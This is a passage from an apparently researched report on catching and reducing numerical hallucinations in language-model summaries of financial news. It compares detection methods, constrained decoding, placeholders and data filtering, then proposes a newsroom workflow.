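|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, first run | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, second run | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The table pools all the test cases for each model. The study's main results instead average the scores from five parts of the test set. With that method, GPT-5.4's score is 0.75 for graded similarity and still 0.49 for semantic entropy.

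That 0.75 is the most encouraging result for financial summaries, but graded similarity did no better than chance with the other three models. For Llama, summaries were usually more similar in hallucinated cases than in sound ones. A publisher that calibrated its warning system on GPT-5.4 could flag the wrong summaries after switching to Llama.

### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token before choosing one. After "yearly savings of £", it might give "45" a probability of 55% and "450" a probability of 40%. If it chose "45", the figure would look certain in the finished summary, but the probabilities would show that the model could easily have written "450". Some companies let customers see these probabilities, so a program can measure the uncertainty without comparing the meanings of several summaries.

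Pawar and colleagues devised TopK, which combines two such signals: the average entropy over the leading candidates for each token, and how much the model's confidence varies between the ten summaries. TopK worked fairly well on the finance and law questions, scoring about 0.74 with GPT-4.1-mini. On financial summaries, it scored 0.61 in one run with the same model and 0.31 in another, so even the better result is hard to trust.

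Part of the problem may be that averaging uncertainty over a whole summary hides a single doubtful figure. An even choice between two digits has an entropy of 0.69, which adds only 0.007 to the average for a 100-token summary. Ordinary uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "rose" or "increased", could easily outweigh that, even though either word is correct.

Token probabilities also fail when the model is confidently wrong. A model that wrongly writes "The job cuts will cost £45m" may be very confident about "45" because the number appears in the article. Across the seven benchmarks, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated cases in which the model's answers all had the same meaning had a lower TopK score than the typical case without a hallucination.

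Access to the probabilities of alternative tokens also matters. GPT-5.4's interface returned only the chosen token, which reduced the entropy part of TopK to zero. On the finance and law questions, increasing the number of candidates from one to three raised TopK's score from 0.62 to 0.72.

Even classifiers trained on both token probabilities and differences in meaning scored only between 0.47 and 0.58 on financial summaries, though they were often the best methods on other benchmarks.

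### Could text similarity hide a wrong digit?

The 99% result doesn't prove that the models repeated the same wrong figures, because the program compared the summaries' overall meaning, not their amounts. It turned each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers representing that meaning, and grouped summaries whose similarity was at least 0.90. Two summaries that differ only in "£45m" and "£450m" share nearly all their words and might easily pass that test. If they did, the six-to-four split in the food company example would also score 0 instead of 0.67.

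This is a hypothesis, because Pawar and colleagues did not test the effect of changing one digit. Their cheque results partly fit it. They note that a misread digit can change the answer without much changing its overall meaning. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored 0.50 on cheques, while TopK scored 0.81. But graded similarity scored 0.77, so the embeddings seem to have retained some useful differences when the answer was short.

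A stricter threshold is unlikely to be enough. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98, and the best entropy measure on financial summaries still scored no more than 0.51. Raising the threshold separates summaries that differ only in wording as well as those that give different amounts. A better test would extract the savings figure from each summary and compare the amounts. This would catch the six-to-four split, but it would miss an error that appeared in all ten summaries.

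### What the labels and texts leave uncertain

The BNY results also depend on how accurately GPT-4.1 labeled the summaries. It checked each one twice against the source and a list of key facts, and the researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if either check found an error. Using two checks this way catches more errors than using one, but it also raises more false alarms. If each check independently flagged 10% of sound summaries, 19% of sound summaries would be mislabeled. Two checks by the same model are also likely to miss some of the same errors. Labeling mistakes could make a useful method look worse than it is, although they wouldn't easily explain why one method works for GPT-5.4 and fails for Llama.

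The study does not score numerical errors separately. It counted a summary as hallucinated whether it dropped the word "preliminary" or gave the wrong revenue, and a method could be better at finding one kind of error than the other. The texts were also synthetic and full of deliberate traps, so summaries of real news stories may contain fewer errors and a different mix of them.

These methods score a summary without using the source article, which is a larger obstacle for publishers. Pawar and colleagues designed their tests for use when no trusted document is available, which suits many open questions, but a news summariser always has the article. If all ten summaries put the food company's savings at £450m, a simple search of the article would show that the figure isn't there.

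## How can a summary be produced so that fewer figures go wrong?

Every check described so far starts with a finished summary. A publisher can also change how the summary is written, mostly by giving the model fewer figures to work out or write down. No study seems to have measured the share of wrong figures in financial news summaries produced with these methods, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

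### Copying sentences

A program that copies whole sentences can't turn £45m into £450m. The simplest such program uses the article's first sentence as the summary, which would have given the correct HK$6m for the RBS fine.

*Financial News Summarization* (Reche, Linhares-Pontes and Torres-Moreno, 2025) tested both copying from the article and language models on 2,000 financial news articles averaging about 700 words. Each method had to produce a one-sentence summary. The table gives two scores for similarity to a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the two texts' meanings.

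| Method | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the article | 0.247 | 0.588 |
| Most "central" sentence (LexRank) | 0.164 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.206 | 0.572 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.226 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.254 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 8,000 similar examples | 0.514 | 0.728 |

Copying the first sentence scored close to GPT-4o-mini, but neither score measures whether the figures are right. The fine-tuned model scored much higher, but may have done so only because it learned to imitate the references, many of which look like headlines. For one takeover disclosure, the reference was "Form 8.3 - Aon PLC". The fine-tuned model wrote exactly that and got a perfect score, though Reche and colleagues call the summary unusable.

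Another reference gets its main figure wrong. According to the article, the European market for all-season tyres will grow *by* $3.42bn between 2020 and 2024, but according to the reference it will grow *to* $3.42bn. The first sentence copied from the article is correct, yet a summary that repeated the mistake would share more words with the reference.

Copied sentences can also mislead once they lose their context. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made by copying text from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reviewers found a problem in 30% of the summaries. Most of these were unclear rather than false, for example because they began with "that's why" and left out the reason. At most 5% linked a sentence or phrase to the wrong thing.

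One of those wrong links involved a figure. A system that copied parts of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". The climbers had died trying to reach the top of Everest, and the clean-up was a separate expedition.

The two systems that chose text to maximise ROUGE had the most problems, while taking the first three sentences caused the fewest. The simplest method therefore seems to be the safest, but it can miss important news. The first sentence about the food company includes the rise in revenue but leaves out the fall in margin and the 1,200 job cuts.

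### Doing the arithmetic in code

If an article doesn't state a growth rate, the model can't copy it, but ordinary code can calculate it before the model starts writing. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chandaliya, 2026) describes a test of this approach from autumn 2023. A program took four days of share prices, calculated the daily changes in price and trading volume, and put them into sentences, which an OpenAI model then summarised. Chandaliya found no invented figures in the summaries for six companies.

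The test is tiny. With no errors in six summaries, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Chandaliya was the only assessor and did not give the same model the raw prices for comparison. The result also applies only to price data, not articles. Other models wrote the project's news summaries, and one of them confused a Russian fine for Google with fines for Apple and the Wikimedia Foundation.

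The OpenAI model also did more than copy the program's sentences. Its summary for Meta gives a 4.49% rise in the share price over several days and an average rise of 8.45% in trading volume. The program's sentences contained only daily changes, so the model must have calculated these figures or made them up. The quoted summary gives too few prices to check them. A safer program would calculate every total and average that the summary might need.

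*Think Fast, Talk Smart* (Cheng, Han and Sun, 2026) reports a much stronger test, though with sleep records instead of financial data. Six models wrote short comments on 280 nights of sleep by 20 people. The table gives the share of figures in the comments that the records did not support. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the results for each model.

| Who did the work | Average error | Range across models |
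|---|---|---|
| Code compared the figures, the model wrote the text | 0.7% | 0.3–2.0% |
| A model compared the figures, then wrote the text | 16.9% | 6.6–26.7% |
| The model did everything from one prompt | 24.5% | 11.0–54.2% |
| The same, with examples and instructions about figures | 23.8% | 3.4–38.9% |

In one published example, a model wrote that a person had slept 1 hour 38 minutes less than their average, when the difference was 1 hour 9 minutes. The average error rate also rose from 0.7% to 4.8% when code did all the calculations but a model prepared the notes for the final writing step. Code should therefore pass the figures on as well as calculate them.

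The version that uses code is cheap to run, at $0.0005 to $0.02 per comment, depending on the model. In Cheng and colleagues' results, it cost slightly more than the single-prompt version with examples for all six models, although they describe it as cheaper than both single-prompt versions. The larger expense is the programming, since somebody has to decide which comparisons matter and write a rule for each.

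Unlike a sleep record, an article also doesn't arrive as a table, so a program can misread its figures. If the program mistakes £2.5bn for this year's revenue, it will calculate the wrong growth rate even if its arithmetic is correct. The method therefore best suits company filings with XBRL tags.

### Filling in the figures afterwards

A program can also insert the figures after the model has written the words. The model receives a table of named source figures and writes a line with placeholders, such as "Half-year revenue rose {growth} to {revenue}". The program then replaces the placeholders with "4%" and "£2.6bn". As long as the model uses the placeholders, it can't drop a zero or change pounds into dollars.

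*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could write summaries with placeholders that link each figure to its entry in a data table. In 20 summaries of basketball matches, more than 99% of the placeholders pointed to the right entry. Looking up the figures from an ordinary summary in the table found the right entry less than half the time, because a match report contains many identical numbers. The links also cut people's checking time by 20%.

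This method reduced quality somewhat. The basketball summaries were generally less similar to human-written ones than the models' ordinary summaries, and in a few settings up to 4% of texts had a placeholder that the program couldn't fill. These models are old, and newer ones probably follow the format better.

Placeholders don't stop a model from choosing the wrong entry. If it writes "The job cuts will cost {yearly_savings}", the summary will read "The job cuts will cost £45m", which copies the figure correctly but presents savings as a cost. A model may also write a number directly instead of using a placeholder.

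Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes checking each figure a model writes just before it appears on screen. The model must attach every figure to a record that gives its value, unit, period and subject. The display program marks a figure as verified only if it matches its record, so a figure without a record is never marked. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proves that the program follows these rules but doesn't report a trial with readers or an error rate.

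The rules still need care because they can accept wrong figures. The paper's introduction treats 6% as a wrong figure for Philippine growth of 5.7%, but a later example accepts it under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers. That rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so it would also accept 6.4%. The check also ignores the surrounding words, so it would pass the £45m mislabelled as the "cost" of the job cuts.

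### Limiting the model's choice of words

A publisher that runs its own model can intervene while the model is writing. The strictest method blocks any token that would lead to a figure not found in the source. After "yearly savings of £", the model could continue with "45" but not "450". Like matching figures after the summary is written, this rule would block the correct £213m operating profit unless code had already added it to the list of allowed figures. It would also let the model wrongly describe the £45m as a cost.

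*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* proposes a simpler rule that blocks all sums of money when the source contains none. The rule would have prevented the clearest inventions by the study's fine-tuned models, but Li and Liu did not test it. A model that has learned to write "operating cash flow of USD" might replace the blocked amount with a vague claim such as "strong operating cash flow", which is harder for a program to detect.

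Strict rules can also fail at simple copying. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages exactly from contracts, scientific articles and computer code, plus random strings of characters. Three small models succeeded 51.9% of the time on average. A rule that allowed only continuations found in the source left the average almost unchanged, at 51.6%. With this rule, the models scored zero on contracts because the required answer format needed characters that the source lacked. A trained add-on that decided when to start and stop copying raised the average to 70.3%. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models tested, copied only 56% of the contract answers perfectly. One wrong character counted as a failure, so these scores greatly overstate the risk of miscopying a short figure.

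A gentler method makes unsupported words less likely without banning them. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, trained a small verifier to judge unfinished sentences. For each likely next token, it estimates the probability *p* that the source supports the text so far. If *p* is below 0.5, the program adds this penalty to the token's score:

λ × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 60% to "£450m" and 40% to "£45m". If the verifier gives "£450m" a *p* of 0.1 and λ is 1, the penalty cuts that option's weight to a ninth. Its probability falls to about 14%, and "£45m" becomes the likely choice.

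With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Harary and colleagues' method raised the share of supported sentences from 81.5% to 87.0% on XSum and from 87.9% to 90.8% on CNN and Daily Mail articles. This removed roughly a quarter to a third of the unsupported sentences, but producing the summaries took about 1.4 times as long. Harary and colleagues used another automatic checker to score the results and give no separate result for figures. The method also needs the model's token scores, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

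*Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PINOCCHIO, a program built for the older BART model. When the article supports none of the available next words, PINOCCHIO deletes the last token and tries another continuation. If it has to go back too often and the model remains uncertain, it produces no summary. Human raters judged 42% of its XSum summaries fully consistent with the article, compared with 29% of BART's.

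PINOCCHIO skipped about a quarter of the articles, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding difficult ones. Most of the summaries it did produce still had a fault. Refusing to write a summary can be useful, but a program needs a good test for when to refuse.

### Filtering the training examples

If summarisers learn to invent figures by training on reference summaries that contain unsupported figures, removing those summaries should help. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* reports a similar experiment. The researchers divided XSum into about 50,000 clean examples and 150,000 possibly faulty ones, and trained models on different mixtures. Models trained on more of the faulty examples wrote fewer factually correct names and other details, though their ROUGE scores could rise. A developer who chose the model with the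 highest ROUGE score might therefore pick a less accurate one.

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) also found that models trained on a smaller, filtered collection of news generally wrote better summaries. But filtering can remove a lot of data. *mFACE* (2022) checked news summaries in 45 languages, and in 42 of them its verifier judged fewer than half of the summaries to be supported by their articles. In Scottish Gaelic, filtering left 557 of 1,313 examples.

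Reference summaries written by experts need filtering too. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), fine-tuning a model on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled its hallucinations, to 57, while making its writing more fluent. A likely reason is that clinicians add things they know about a patient that aren't in the notes. Financial journalists may do the same with companies they cover.

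Developers can also keep faulty summaries and use them to train the model to avoid the faulty words. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark unsupported words in summaries by four small models. It compared training on clean summaries alone with training that also penalised the marked words. On XSum, the best version raised one automatic measure of support from 0.906 to 0.935. The gain is modest, and nobody verified GPT-4o's markings.

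Only publishers that train a model can use filtering, and it carries the risks of fine-tuning described earlier. A useful training set would also include summaries that leave out a figure because it isn't in the source.

### Asking the model to quote or leave out

A publisher can instruct the model to copy every figure exactly as it appears in the article, with its unit and period, and to omit any figure it can't find there. This takes almost no effort and works with any model.

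The sleep study gives reason not to rely on this. Its fullest prompt combined instructions about figures with examples and tidier tables. GPT-5 nano's error rate fell from 54.2% to 3.4%, but four of the six models made more numerical errors than with the plainer prompt. Since several things changed at once, the instructions may not have caused the extra errors. A publisher should still compare prompts on its own stories and repeat the test after changing models.

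Asking the model to give the sentence number for the source of each figure is more useful, because a program can check the answer. The program can also use that number to copy the sentence from the source, instead of relying on the model to reproduce it.

### How many figures to keep

The easiest way to avoid wrong figures is to leave figures out. In the earlier example with a 1% error rate, cutting a summary from ten figures to three would lower its chance of containing an error from 9.6% to 3.0%.

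It seems better to choose the two or three facts that make the story news, and keep the figures needed to understand each one, than to leave out every figure. A summary without figures, such as "revenue rose, the margin fell and the company will cut jobs", is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. Leaving out only the awkward figures, such as the fall in margin, is worse.

### A possible order of work for a newsroom

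The following procedure is a synthesis of the evidence in this and earlier sections. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Use the article's first sentence if it makes sense alone and covers the main news. The remaining steps are for stories that need more.
2. List the figures in the full article, including the headline. Record each one's unit, period, subject and sentence. For company results, compare them with the official filing.
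3. Calculate any changes or totals in code, and round them no more finely than the source allows.
4. Ask the model for two or three sentences with placeholders for the figures, and allow it to omit any of them. Reject a draft in which it has typed a figure itself.
5. Fill in the placeholders, then use a verifier or a second model to compare each sentence with the article. This step should concentrate on figures attached to the wrong thing or period, which the earlier steps don't prevent.
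6. Send flagged sentences and the most important figures to an editor before publication.
7. Start again if the article changes.

For the food company, the summary might read: "Half-year revenue rose 4% to £2.6bn, but the operating margin fell to 8.2% from 8.5%. The company will cut 1,200 jobs." This has five figures, not counting "half-year". It leaves out the £45m saving, which readers can find in the article.

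An editor with little time should first check the figures that readers might trade on before they open the article, such as earnings, forecasts, interest rates and the dates when policies take effect. Among these, figures from exclusive stories should come first, since there is no press release to check them against.

The next priority is any figure easily confused with another in the source, such as an adjusted margin with an unadjusted one, or quarterly revenue with annual revenue. Calculated figures and changes in percentages come after that. A program can compare digits more reliably than a tired person can, so the editor should read the sentence around each figure.

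The editors' workload depends mainly on how many summaries they have to check. If each check takes one minute, checking 2,000 summaries a day would take about 33 hours of editors' time. If a tenth of them cover company results or other market-moving news, checking only those would take a little over three hours. An editor could sample the rest to find out how often the automatic checks miss an error.

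A newsroom should not publish a summary if its main figure doesn't appear in the source and code can't calculate it from the figures that do. It should also withhold the summary if the article contradicts itself, or if a checker disputes an important figure and no editor is free to settle it. If removing a doubtful figure would change the impression the story gives, the newsroom should withhold the whole summary rather than just delete the sentence. Readers can manage with the headline and the article for a few minutes, especially when the numbers are still changing.
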